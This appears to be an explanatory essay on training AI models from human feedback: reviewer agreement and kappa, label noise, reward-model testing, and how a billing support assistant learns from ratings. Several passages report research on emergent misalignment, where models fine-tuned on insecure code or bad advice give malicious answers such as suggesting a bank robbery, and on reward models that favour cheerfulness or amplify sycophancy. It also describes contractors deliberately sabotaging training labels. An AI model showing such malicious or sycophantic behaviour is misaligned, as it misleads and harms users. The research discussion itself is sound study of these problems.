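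Even with a rule in its prompt, an assistant may not follow it. *PolicyGuard* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, handled only about 72% of customer-service tasks correctly with the company's policy in its instructions. In *PolicyGuide*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) turned each policy into a map of steps and had a second model check the agent's progress against it. That raised a consistency score, which counts only tasks the agent gets right in all four attempts, from 0.42 to 0.62. Newer models may do better, but when a rule has several steps, it seems necessary to check that the assistant follows it.

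A single comment can still be very efficient here. If reversals slow to ten days, one stored comment saying so can correct every reply about them. But the work grows with the number of rules. One comment about coldness might cover thousands of situations, while a company with 200 billing rules needs at least 200 statements, most of which it probably has in a manual already.

### What the model learns carries over to new cases

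LIMA again gives some support. Zhou and colleagues rated 45% of its replies excellent and 20% failures on 20 requests unlike anything in its training set. On a random sample of 50 requests, most of which had a related training example, 50% were excellent and 12% were failures. The gap is modest, though the samples are small.

Lessons can carry over too far. *RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024) studied one-sentence instructions such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss." Putting the instruction in the prompt led the model to apply it where it didn't belong. With the existing training methods the paper tested, the better a model obeyed the feedback where it applied, the more its behaviour changed elsewhere.

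Their remedy was to teach the model when the feedback applied and when it didn't. From one sentence of feedback, GPT-4 wrote some requests that the feedback applied to and others that only looked related. For feedback asking for only code in reply to Python questions, one of the lookalikes asked whether Python or another language was more popular. They trained the model to follow the feedback on the relevant requests and to answer the lookalikes, along with a set of unrelated requests, as it had before. This cut misplaced changes by 30%, and the model followed the feedback about as well. For "too cold", the lookalikes might include a polite question about an invoice from a customer who isn't upset.

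In 2025, a team led by Jan Betley reported a more alarming case than misplaced apologies. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced emergent misalignment at OpenAI and extended the finding to bad advice in eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, one model answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurd advice. Reinforcement learning produced the same effect when the grader rewarded wrong answers, so a score alone can be enough to cause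 it.

Their explanation supports the idea that feedback selects behaviour. In pre-training, a model learns many characters from text, including villains. A villain would give bad advice, so training on bad advice makes the whole character more active, including its other habits. The team used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal activity into parts people can interpret, and found one part that responded most strongly to speech by morally dubious characters. Increasing that part's activity made a normal model misbehave, and reducing it largely restored normal behaviour in a misaligned model. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced similar parts of four open models to web pages about villains and domination.

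It is unclear how far this threatens an ordinary product. The experiments mostly used training data that another model had written to be wrong. When Wang and colleagues trained on ordinary text written by people, broad misbehaviour appeared only if the model was already slightly misaligned or had become slightly incoherent. Vetter and colleagues concluded that a similar subject is not enough to cause the effect, and that the structure or phrasing of the replies also matters. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the damage to a single model also varied from question to question.

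On the other hand, a training set can cause misalignment even when only some of its examples are bad. With health advice, mild misalignment appeared when a quarter of the answers were subtly wrong, though with code it took three quarters. On a hard subject, careless reviewers could approve enough wrong answers to make up a quarter of the training set. Suppose an assistant gets 40 of 100 billing questions wrong, and reviewers approve all 60 right answers and half of the wrong ones. Then 20 of the 80 approved answers, or a quarter, are wrong.

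The same experiments also provide some of the best evidence that a few examples can change a model's behaviour substantially. Fine-tuning the misaligned model on just 120 examples of secure code cut its rate of malicious answers to 0.1%. Fine-tuning it on good health advice, which was unrelated to the original fault, cut the rate to 0.5%. A small set of examples can therefore change behaviour far outside its subject. Whether that helps depends on what the examples have in common, which the people who chose them may not have noticed.

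### Reviewers' mistakes cancel out

This premise is about many reviews taken together, and it is true under conditions that can be stated exactly. Suppose a reply has a true quality *q*, and reviewer *i* gives it the score

*sᵢ = q + eᵢ*

where *eᵢ* is that reviewer's error. The average of many scores approaches *q* if three things are true. There has to be one right answer, so that *q* is the same for every reviewer. The errors have to average zero, with as many reviewers scoring too high as too low, allowing for the size of their mistakes. And the errors have to be independent, so that one reviewer's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.

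If a tired reviewer clicks 3 instead of 4 for the curt reply about the double charge, it does little harm, because somebody else will click 5 by accident. But the conditions fail if some reviewers think a support assistant should be brisk, if nearly everyone overrates confident replies, or if the whole team misreads the same line in the guideline.

Even where the conditions hold, this premise supports collecting many cheap judgements rather than a few, because errors cancel only when there are many of them. With a handful of reviewed examples, the company needs each judgement to be right.

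### Thirty comments or 3,000 clicks

Suppose the support company can have either 30 comments from a careful billing expert, who spends an hour on them, or 3,000 thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from customers. In theory, the ratings could carry up to 3,000 bits. The expert's comments would carry only about 270, assuming each carries the roughly 9 bits that a specific comment can.

The expert can check the billing system before commenting and correct false promises. Most customers can't check it, and they will probably like the reply that promises a refund tonight. But they know better than the expert whether a reply reassured them.

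For tone, either clicks or the expert's review could select a behaviour the model already has, although it would take longer to learn from clicks that coldness was the problem. Clicks are nearly useless for private rules. If reversals now take ten days, a thousand thumbs down on replies that give the old figure won't reveal the new one, but the expert can write it down.

The comments depend much more than the clicks on carrying over to new cases. Thirty conversations can't include every kind of complaint, so the system has to guess how widely each comment applies, and it may guess wrong. The clicks leave fewer gaps because they come from whatever customers ask about. The wording matters too. When Ye and Benton had a strong model turn the same expert critiques into grading instructions several times, the resulting graders differed more from one another than graders built from differently chosen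 examples did.

Feedback from clicks is reliable only if individual mistakes cancel out. The expert's comments don't depend on this, but nothing cancels the expert's own mistakes. If the expert is out of date and writes that reversals still take five to seven days, the assistant will tell every customer so. Another expert could catch that in a few minutes by reading the 30 comments. Nobody can find an error in 3,000 clicks that way, and if most of the customers who press thumbs down are angry about the bill, the next 3,000 clicks will contain the same error.

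## Kinds of inconsistent feedback

Reviewers' mistakes can only cancel out if they are mistakes, and two people can judge the same reply differently without either of them making one. Suppose two reviewers, Ana and Ben, read the curt reply about the double charge. Ana passes it and Ben fails it. There are at least five possible explanations:

- Ana was tired and would have failed the reply on another day.
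- Ana likes a brisk support assistant and Ben likes a warm one, and neither is going to change their mind.
- One rule in the guideline favours the curt reply and another counts against it, or Ben has read a newer version than Ana.
- Ben had no firm view on tone on Monday but formed one after reading forty curt replies.
- Ana didn't read the reply, or asked a chatbot for the verdict, or wants to harm the product.

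The company's records show one pass and one fail in each case. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) draws on a review of 132 publications and interviews with ten researchers who had worked on annotation teams. It reports that problems that look alike in the results often need different changes to the process. To tell the explanations apart, a company needs to test for each one and know how often its reviewers differ.

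### Agreement rates and kappa

The agreement rate is the share of examples on which two reviewers give the same judgement. It is easy to calculate and easy to misread, because people who ignore the replies also agree some of the time. If Ana and Ben each chose between two replies by tossing a coin, they would match on half of them. A standard measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (agreement rate − chance rate) / (1 − chance rate)

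A kappa of 0 means reviewers agree as often as expected by chance, 1 means they always agree, and a negative value means they agree less often than chance.

Ouyang and colleagues (2022) reported that the labellers who produced their training data agreed with each other about 73% of the time, which gives a kappa of 0.46. *The Human Factor* (Páez Franco, 2024) reports a rate of 63% for Anthropic's work of the same year, which gives a kappa of 0.26. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because Anthropic's measures agreement between crowd workers and researchers. Anthropic also gave its crowd workers little guidance. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) quotes the company's explanation that it largely let them use their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful.

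The chance rate depends on the number of answers to choose from. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), OpenAI's researchers agreed with its contractors on the best of four summaries 46% of the time. This is well below 63%, but random guesses would match only 25% of the time, so the kappa is 0.28.

What an agreement rate means also depends on how common each answer is. Suppose Ana and Ben each pass 95% of billing replies. If they did so at random, without reading the replies, they would still agree on 90.5% of them. An agreement rate of 92% therefore gives a kappa of only 0.16. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) reports this problem with three AI graders, which had high agreement on one question because nearly all the answers fell into one class. The paper also gives a kappa of 0.60 as a common bar for strong agreement between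 people. With two equally likely answers, reviewers need to agree 80% of the time to reach that bar.

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) advises teams to report agreement between reviewers using a measure that corrects for chance, rather than a percentage. Cohen's kappa suits two reviewers, and Fleiss' kappa suits several who all see every example. Krippendorff's alpha also works when each reviewer sees only some of the examples, as is normal in a project with thousands of contractors.

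Reviewers agree more about some questions than others. In *RMB* (2024), students comparing replies agreed on which was more harmless far more often than on which was more helpful. *HREF* (2024) used four reviewers per pair and found 67% agreement on average, ranging from 59.5% to 74.3% across 11 types of task. In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), agreement between labellers and researchers ranged from about 65% for the least skilled labellers on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most skilled on the easiest.

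The kappas below follow from the rounded rates, on the assumption that every answer was equally likely.

| Work | Who judged | Choice | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* | Researchers and contractors | Best of four, judged on sentiment | 38% | 0.17 |
| *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* | Researchers and contractors | Best of four summaries | 46% | 0.28 |
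| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Labellers with each other | Better of two summaries | 72% | 0.44 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Labellers who made the training data | Better of two replies | 73% | 0.46 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Other labellers | Better of two replies | 77% | 0.54 |
| Anthropic in 2022, according to Páez Franco | Researchers and crowd workers | Better of two replies | 63% | 0.26 |
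| *RMB* | Students | More helpful of two replies | 70% | 0.40 |
| *RMB* | Students | More harmless of two replies | 86% | 0.72 |

Ouyang and colleagues chose their training labellers with a screening test. The other labellers, who had not taken the test, agreed with one another slightly more often than the screened group did.

### What an agreement rate implies about mistakes

An agreement rate can be converted into an error rate under a strong assumption. Suppose every pair of replies has one right answer, and each reviewer independently gets it wrong with probability *e*. Two reviewers then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

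agreement = (1 − *e*)² + *e*²

An agreement rate of 73% implies an error rate of about 16% per reviewer, and 63% implies about 25%. If these mistakes were all independent, they would cancel out when the feedback is combined.

One result seems to support the assumption. On part of OpenAI's summary data, a single labeller agreed with the researchers 72% of the time and the majority of three labellers agreed with them 77% of the time, close to the formula's prediction of about 78%. The prediction would have been too high if labellers had been unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, because a majority of three would then have done no better than one person.

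But the formula can't distinguish a mistake from a minority taste. If 83% of careful people prefer the warm reply and 17% prefer the curt one, two people picked at random will agree exactly as often as two people who each make a mistake 17% of the time. Pooling three verdicts will also bring the result closer to the majority's view by the same amount. The summary data is therefore as consistent with a fairly steady minority wanting something else as it is with people making mistakes.

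There are other reasons to doubt the assumption. Researchers on the summary project agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, even though they had designed the task, so there may often have been no single right answer. Reviewers also make mistakes at different rates. If Anthropic's researchers had been right every time, its crowd workers would have been wrong in 37% of cases, not 25%.

Reviewers can also make the same mistake, which raises their agreement rate. If Ana and Ben both like the reckless reply that promises a refund tonight, they agree and are both wrong. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of a UCLA research team that sorted television programmes by how violent they were. The team worked so hard on agreement that it put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime show *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

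### A reviewer who judges differently on another day

The company can test whether a reviewer's judgements are stable by showing them the same example again after a delay, without mentioning that it is a repeat. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) asked people how similar two replies were, and later showed them some of the pairs again with the replies swapped. The reviewers were very consistent with themselves but less consistent with each other. Krippendorff's alpha between reviewers was 0.61 for similarity of form and only 0.33 for similarity of meaning. At least in that study, tiredness and mood explain little of the difference between reviewers.

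A handful of repeats isn't enough to show whether a reviewer is consistent. A reviewer who chooses between two answers at random will match their own earlier choices half the time on average, and about one in 17 such reviewers will match on 14 or more out of 20. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) recommends repeating 5% to 8% of each reviewer's examples, with at least 20 other examples before each repeat and at least 15 to 20 repeats per reviewer.

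Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that some judgements are not preferences. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions on which they have no opinion, and give a different answer when asked again. Reviewers, too, have to enter a score whether or not they have a view. In PRISM, a public set of scores for chatbot replies, one person saw a chatbot answer "Hello" with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" on three occasions and scored the reply 10, 50 and 100.

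Researchers found 44 cases in PRISM in which the same person gave identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart. They judged that 25 of these exchanges gave the reviewer nothing to have a preference about. In 14 others, they thought the reviewer had formed a view on the spot from whatever stood out. One person gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model an 87 and later a 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. In four cases the reviewer had probably not read carefully, and in one the reviewer seemed to have a real but unsettled opinion. The researchers selected these cases because the scores differed, so the counts don't show how often reviewers have no real preference across all judgements. The classification also depends on the researchers' interpretation of why people changed their scores.

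In the PluriHarms dataset, 100 people rated how harmful it would be to answer various requests. Researchers divided these raters into a more consistent half and a less consistent half and simulated panels of five. Removing the less consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. The more consistent half also gave harm scores about 13 points higher on a 100-point scale.

This is weaker evidence about unstable reviewers than it sounds, because nobody in PluriHarms rated the same request twice. The team measured how much each person's scores varied across different requests on the same theme, compared with how much that person's scores varied in general. By this measure, someone who scores every request about self-harm at 90 is consistent, while someone who scores a worried question differently from a dangerous one is not. So the less consistent raters might be the ones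 who judged case by case. In the paper's appendix, 17 verdicts changed when the panels contained only consistent raters and 11 when they contained only inconsistent ones, so some verdicts change whichever half the company keeps. The result still shows that verdicts on harm can depend heavily on who is on a small panel. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters by consistency would improve a reward model.

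A separate test on the same data gives more convincing evidence. For three pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of the paired scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to the same request in different technical terms.

### Reviewers who differ for lasting reasons

*The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) avoids the word "disagreement" when careful reviewers reach different judgements, because the word implies that they can't both be right. Ana and Ben can both be right about the curt reply if some customers like a brisk answer.

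The repeat test is a start, since people with settled views will give the same verdict again. But it can't show whether they differ over what they want or over what the guideline means. As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, a reviewer who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and another who always takes it to mean "emotionally supportive" will both pass. The company therefore needs to have reviewers discuss their differences and then judge the examples again separately. The seven reviewers in *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026) did this. They judged a shared set of examples alone, attended a workshop to resolve their differences, and then judged alone again. If a difference disappears, it was probably a misunderstanding. If it survives, it is probably a lasting disagreement. (Some people will give way to a confident colleague, which is a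 good reason to have them judge alone the second time.)

Kraus and Kroll's scale of how subjective a task is suggests where to expect lasting disagreement. At one end are things anyone can count, such as whether the reply mentions five to seven days. In the middle are things a guideline can define but that leave some doubt, such as whether the reply explains the second charge. At the other end are things reviewers have to judge from their own experience, such as whether the reply is cold.

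*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence on how common lasting disagreement is. It uses two sets of comparisons, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, for which every reviewer's judgement was available, not only the combined result. Reviewers preferred opposite replies in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs on which every reviewer had at most a slight preference. The kappas were 0.27 and 0.39 respectively. The researchers read samples of these pairs and recorded the likely causes. A pair could have more than one cause, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

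| Likely cause of the difference | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| A request with more than one reasonable meaning | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| How much expertise the reply assumes | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Refusals on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
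| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals because the model said it couldn't do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |

According to Zhang and colleagues, more than 75% of the differences involved matters such as length, complexity or the meaning of an unclear request. Even the errors in the last row are mistakes in the replies, which some reviewers may have missed and others may have considered minor.

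These shares probably overstate the role of taste somewhat, because the researchers inferred the causes from the replies without asking the reviewers. A random choice between a long reply and a short one would look like a preference about length. The researchers also agreed only moderately with one another about the causes, with kappas just under 0.6. Still, random clicking would have to be extremely common to explain most of the table.

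### Guidelines that conflict or change

Careful reviewers with the same tastes can still disagree about the curt reply, because "keep it short and professional" supports a pass and "reassure upset customers" supports a fail.

Buyl and colleagues compare two replies by asking which one follows each principle better. If the principles favour different replies, they conflict, and the reviewer has to choose between them. If every principle that applies favours the same reply, the reviewer has no choice to make. If no principle favours either reply, the reviewer can choose either one.

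Buyl and colleagues applied 21 principles to two public sets of safety comparisons, using GPT-4o to decide which reply each principle favoured. The principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of pairs. Even where the principles agreed, people had chosen the other reply 28.9% of the time in Anthropic's set and 14.4% of the time in a set from Peking University. The researchers call such choices arbitrary, which seems too harsh. Neither dataset comes with a full list of the principles behind it, and the 21 came from a separate project, so reviewers can hardly have meant to follow them. GPT-4o may also have misapplied some. The method would be fairer to a company's own reviewers, because the company can test their choices against the rules it gave them.

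Guidelines also change. One contractor said that Project Lily's do, and Ouyang and colleagues changed theirs deliberately. They told labellers to put helpfulness to the user first when judging replies for training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A labeller comparing the same two replies to a harmful request could therefore follow the instructions correctly both times and prefer a different reply each time.

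To detect this kind of change, the company can sort verdicts by the guideline version in force when the reviewer gave them. If many reviewers change their verdicts on similar replies on the same date, the guideline is the likely cause. This only works if the company records the version with each verdict.

### Standards that shift because of reviewing

Reviewers may also change their standards while the guideline stays the same. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues call this criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). They asked nine language model practitioners to grade a model's outputs, using a tool that turned the practitioners' criteria into automatic checks. The model's usual task was to pick out the names of people, companies and other things in 100 tweets.

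Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after seeing a new type of bad output, although the tool made them restart the process to do so. The same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. For example, two participants began by failing any output that contained something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they decided that it was enough if most of the items were proper nouns. Some went back and changed earlier grades. One said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

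Nine people doing one kind of task is limited evidence, and these participants wrote their own standards rather than applying someone else's. Contractors with a detailed guideline may drift less, though a word such as "cold" in the guideline would still leave plenty of room for drift.

The company can test for drift by having reviewers grade their earliest examples again at the end. If Ben's standard has shifted, most of the changes will go in one direction, and Ben will be able to explain them, for instance by saying that an explanation without an apology no longer seems good enough. If Ben's judgement is unstable, some passes will become fails and about as many fails will become passes. The test can miss drift in people who try hard to be consistent. One of Shankar's participants twice gave an output a bad grade only to match earlier grades, without believing it was bad.

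### Careless, automated and hostile reviewing

The tests so far assume that reviewers are trying. Cox reported that contractors working on OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI, which one contractor said happened "all the time". Another admitted using AI and had received a termination letter about the "authenticity" of the work. This contractor said the job brought no joy or sense of contributing to society.

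Another contractor, who had worked on models for several AI companies, sometimes chose replies at random and sometimes picked the worst one on purpose to sabotage the training. Nobody knows how common this is, and most people who sabotage training have no reason to talk to a journalist.

The company can catch random clicking with the repeat test, or by including examples with an obvious answer. The similarity study used pairs of identical replies for this purpose, and in its second round reviewers gave 15 of 16 such pairs a 5 on a five-point scale. Someone who always picks the worse reply will pass the repeat test because their choices are consistent, but the company can catch them by comparing their choices with other people's. A random clicker agrees with any colleague about half the time, which gives a kappa of 0. On the simple model above, someone who always picks the wrong reply would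 agree with a typical colleague only 16% of the time, for a kappa of −0.68. A company that gives each example to just one reviewer can't make this comparison. A patient saboteur could also be harder to catch by answering honestly most of the time.

Automated reviewing is harder to detect. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) had language models repeat the work of human coders from 14 earlier studies. On tasks where people agreed fairly well, their average alpha with each other was 0.61, and all but the oldest model scored between 0.47 and 0.64 with people. On harder tasks, people had an alpha of 0.28 with each other, while the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44 with people. The tasks involved labelling texts, not judging chatbot replies, but the results suggest that a reviewer who pastes everything into a chatbot would have an ordinary agreement rate.

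Auditors of OpenAI-related work therefore look for other signs of AI use, including repetitive words, punctuation typical of AI and very quick work. Their instructions forbid AI detection tools as unreliable, and require them to judge the overall pattern and not to reveal what made them suspicious. Most of these signs appear only in written comments, so if a reviewer submits only a score from 1 to 7, copied from a chatbot, and waits a few minutes before entering it, the auditor has very little evidence.

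### Testing Ana and Ben

If Ana makes random mistakes on 16% of replies, she will still give the same verdict twice about 73% of the time, so if she passed the curt reply again, that would be weak evidence of a settled view. The company therefore needs to retest both reviewers on perhaps 20 billing replies that they have already judged, mixed with a few that have obvious answers.

| Explanation | The reviewer sees old replies again | The reviewers discuss the guideline and judge again | Replies with an obvious answer |
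|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable judgement | Verdicts change in both directions | Some differences remain, but not always the same ones | Mostly right |
| Lasting disagreement | Verdicts stay the same | The same difference remains | Right |
| Conflicting guideline | Verdicts stay the same | They trace the difference to different rules | Right |
| Shifting standard | Verdicts change mostly in one direction | The reviewer can explain the new standard | Right |
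| Random clicking | About half the verdicts change | The reviewer struggles to explain any verdict | Often wrong |
| Using a chatbot | Verdicts mostly stay the same | The reviewer may struggle to explain verdicts | Usually right |
| Sabotage | Verdicts may stay the same | The explanations may sound fine | Wrong, unless the reviewer recognises the test |

Suppose Ana and Ben each review 20 replies twice, give the same verdict on 18 of them, and judge the obvious replies correctly. They are then very unlikely to be clicking at random. If both of Ben's changed verdicts went from pass to fail because of tone, his standard may be shifting, but two changes are too few to show that.

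The company then asks them to judge the curt reply against one rule at a time. Both agree that it is short and professional but doesn't reassure the customer. Ana had given more weight to one rule and Ben to the other, and the guideline didn't rank the rules. A manager decides that reassurance comes first when a customer is upset, and the two judge the reply again separately. If Ana now fails it, the conflict in the guideline probably explains the whole disagreement. But Ana might pass it again because, on reflection, she thinks a clear refund date is all the reassurance a customer needs. She and Ben would then have a lasting disagreement about what reassures people, which nobody could see until the manager ranked the rules.

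## What a model learns from inconsistent feedback

Why Ana and Ben disagree matters a great deal once thousands of verdicts like theirs have gone into training. The company can mostly make up for lapses in attention by collecting more reviews. But when most reviewers make the same mistake, training passes it on to the product and can make it more common there than it was among the reviewers.

### Random mistakes

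Suppose a share *p* of careful reviewers would choose the warm reply over the curt one, and slips flip a share *e* of all verdicts. The warm reply wins when a reviewer favours it and doesn't slip, or favours the curt one and does. Its share of the recorded wins is therefore

(1 − *e*) × *p* + *e* × (1 − *p*) = *e* + (1 − 2*e*) × *p*

In the earlier example *p* was 0.73. If labellers mistakenly flip 16% of verdicts, the rate implied by the agreement among Ouyang's labellers, the recorded share for the warm reply falls to 0.66, which is still a majority. As long as the error rate *e* is below one half, any preference above one half stays above it, so random mistakes don't change the order of the replies.

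When random errors flip a fraction *e* of reviewers' choices, the winner's lead over 50% shrinks to 1 − 2*e* times its original size. Detecting a lead half as large takes four times as many comparisons, because the uncertainty in a measured share falls only with the square root of the number of reviews. The number of reviews needed therefore grows by a factor of about 1 / (1 − 2*e*)², and by more when careful reviewers would have been nearly unanimous.

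| Share of verdicts flipped | Lead that remains | Reviews needed |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 68% | 2.2 times as many |
| 24.5% | 51% | 3.8 times |
| 30% | 40% | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 20% | 25 times |
| 50% | None | No number is enough |

The 24.5% row matches the 63% agreement in Anthropic's 2022 work. If mistakes are independent and both answers are equally likely, the multiplier is one divided by kappa, so a kappa of 0.46 means 2.2 times as many reviews.

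Estimates of *e* in real data differ widely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts it mostly between 5% and 20%, while *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) puts it between 20% and 40%. The higher range counts every verdict that differs from a reference such as an expert's judgement, so it probably includes many differences of taste.

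Random mistakes also weaken the effect of training. With 16% of verdicts flipped, the gap between the warm and curt scores falls from 1 to 0.65. The assistant that went from 20% warm replies to 40% at a penalty strength of 1 would reach only 32%. Developers could get back to 40% by lowering the penalty strength to 0.65, if they knew the error rate and had enough comparisons to trust the scores.

Gao, Alon and Metzler measured how wrong feedback affects training. They used a large reward model to judge which of two replies was better, corrupted between 5% and 50% of its verdicts, and trained a small language model on the results. They then counted how often the large model rated the trained model's reply above the starting model's. Below 30% corruption, ten more percentage points of corruption lowered this win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30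 points. The trained model still won more than half the time at 45% corruption, but lost more than half when the verdicts were pure chance. Three ways of generating the mistakes lowered the win rate by similar amounts at the same corruption rate. None of them biased the verdicts consistently in one direction, so the finding doesn't extend to mistakes that reviewers share.

Human comparisons give a similar curve. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, trained a 3-billion-weight Llama model on Anthropic's helpfulness data with direct preference optimisation. GPT-5 preferred the trained model's replies to the starting model's 85.4% of the time with the original labels, 80.4% after the team flipped 20% of the labels, and 69.8% after they flipped 40%. The original labels already contained mistakes. If a quarter of them were wrong,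 flipping 40% at random raised the share of wrong labels to 45%, and the model still learned something useful. For a smaller model, with 1.7 billion weights, the preference rate fell from 75.4% to 58.2%.

### Why the usual test misses the damage

Developers usually test a reward model's accuracy by measuring how often it ranks the better of two replies first. Random labeling mistakes have little effect on accuracy until they are very common. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reported that accuracy barely changed until 30% to 40% of the labels were flipped, although the models' confidence fell. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained on clean labels scored 84.3% on a standard test. It scored 75.7% with half its labels replaced at random and 53.2%, close to chance, with all of them replaced.

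In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) swapped between 0% and 50% of the labels in Anthropic's public data and trained reward models of two sizes. In the model with 86 million weights, the average score gap between better and worse replies halved when 16.3% of the labels were swapped. In the model with 2 billion weights, it halved at 32.6%. For close pairs, the arithmetic above puts the halving point at 25%. With 10% of the labels swapped, accuracy on the usual test fell by only 0.9 points, a drop few developers would investigate.

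Wu then used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 replies. The more labels Wu had swapped, the less this improved quality, as judged by a reward model trained on the unswapped labels. With 50% of labels swapped, the chosen replies were no better than random ones. Yet the scores each corrupted model gave its chosen replies kept rising as it had more to choose from, as happens in over-optimisation.

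Swapped labels can come from software as well as from people. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used public dataset. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred reply in nearly half the examples. Someone found the bug by inspecting the data by hand, months after its release. Asking reviewers to explain their choices may not help much. Wu had 50 people compare replies, then sometimes showed them the reply they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They failed to notice in 91% of 200 such cases. One reviewer praised the swapped reply as specific and accurate, although it wrongly called Lucifer a planet.

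An earlier experiment shows that the usual test can miss other faults that affect the finished assistant. *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studied the consistency of reward models, not of reviewers. It called a reward model inconsistent if it confused similar questions, such as what RAM and ROM stand for. Given a question, its correct answer and the correct answer to a similar question, standard reward models chose the right answer 53.6% of the time, compared with 82.8% for people. The team trained one chatbot with a standard reward model and another with a reward model that had extra training on similar questions. Human raters preferred the second chatbot's answers 42.2% of the time and the first's 31.1%, and were unsure about the rest. The second chatbot scored 57.8% for usefulness, compared with 50.9% for the first, but its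 factual accuracy was hardly different.

### Mistakes on close calls

People make more labeling mistakes when two replies are close in quality, and those mistakes do the most harm. When Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the reward model lost nearly all its signal, while swapping the 30% with the largest gaps left most of it intact. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) had already reported that the 20% of pairs with the weakest preferences made a reward model worse, and that reversing labels identified as wrong made it better.

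Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, tested this on whole assistants. They trained a reward model on Anthropic's data, kept only the pairs with the largest score gaps, and trained a new reward model on those. They then trained assistants against both. With all the data, GPT-4 preferred the Llama-2-7B assistant's replies to the ones reviewers had originally chosen 80.1% of the time. With the 60% of pairs that had the largest gaps, the figure was 89.8%. Random subsets reached at most about 80.5%, so the gain didn't come just from using less data. These are the best results from several cut-offs, so they slightly overstate the method's benefit. Going much below half the data made the assistants worse, perhaps because the remaining preferences were too simple.

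The experiment can't show that the discarded labels were mistakes. GPT-4 agreed with the original label less than half the time on the fifth of pairs with the smallest gaps, compared with 83% of the time on the fifth with the largest. But pairs on which careful people have different tastes would also have small gaps. The filter may have removed mistakes, differences in taste, or both, and an assistant that GPT-4 prefers may not suit the people whose labels were discarded.

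### Mistakes that reviewers share

Suppose reviewers can't check refund dates and so all overrate the reckless reply by the same amount, *b*. If its true quality is *q*, the average of their scores approaches *q* + *b* as reviews accumulate. In the over-optimisation example, an expert would have given that reply −1, but the reward model gave it 2.2. A thousand more reviews from the same people would bring the estimate closer to 2.2.

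It can be hard to tell from a reward model's behaviour whether it has learned a mistake that reviewers share or overcome their random ones. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) examined an open reward model trained on Anthropic's data and found that it gave the higher score to the reply the reviewer had rejected in 26% of pairs. If slips had flipped a quarter of the labels, a reward model that always scored the better reply higher would also contradict about a quarter of them. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the reviewer on only 34% of the pairs where the reward model had contradicted the reviewer both before and after training on this data. This could mean that the reviewers slipped or that the two AI models share a preference. When the team rewrote replies in a more positive tone, the reward model contradicted reviewers more often, which suggests that it was rewarding cheerfulness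 in itself.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training makes a shared leaning worse. A customer may be sure the second charge is a mistake when it is really for a second account they opened, and the assistant can agree with them or correct them. Training makes agreement more common exactly when the average of exp(score / penalty strength) is higher among the agreeing replies than among the correcting ones.

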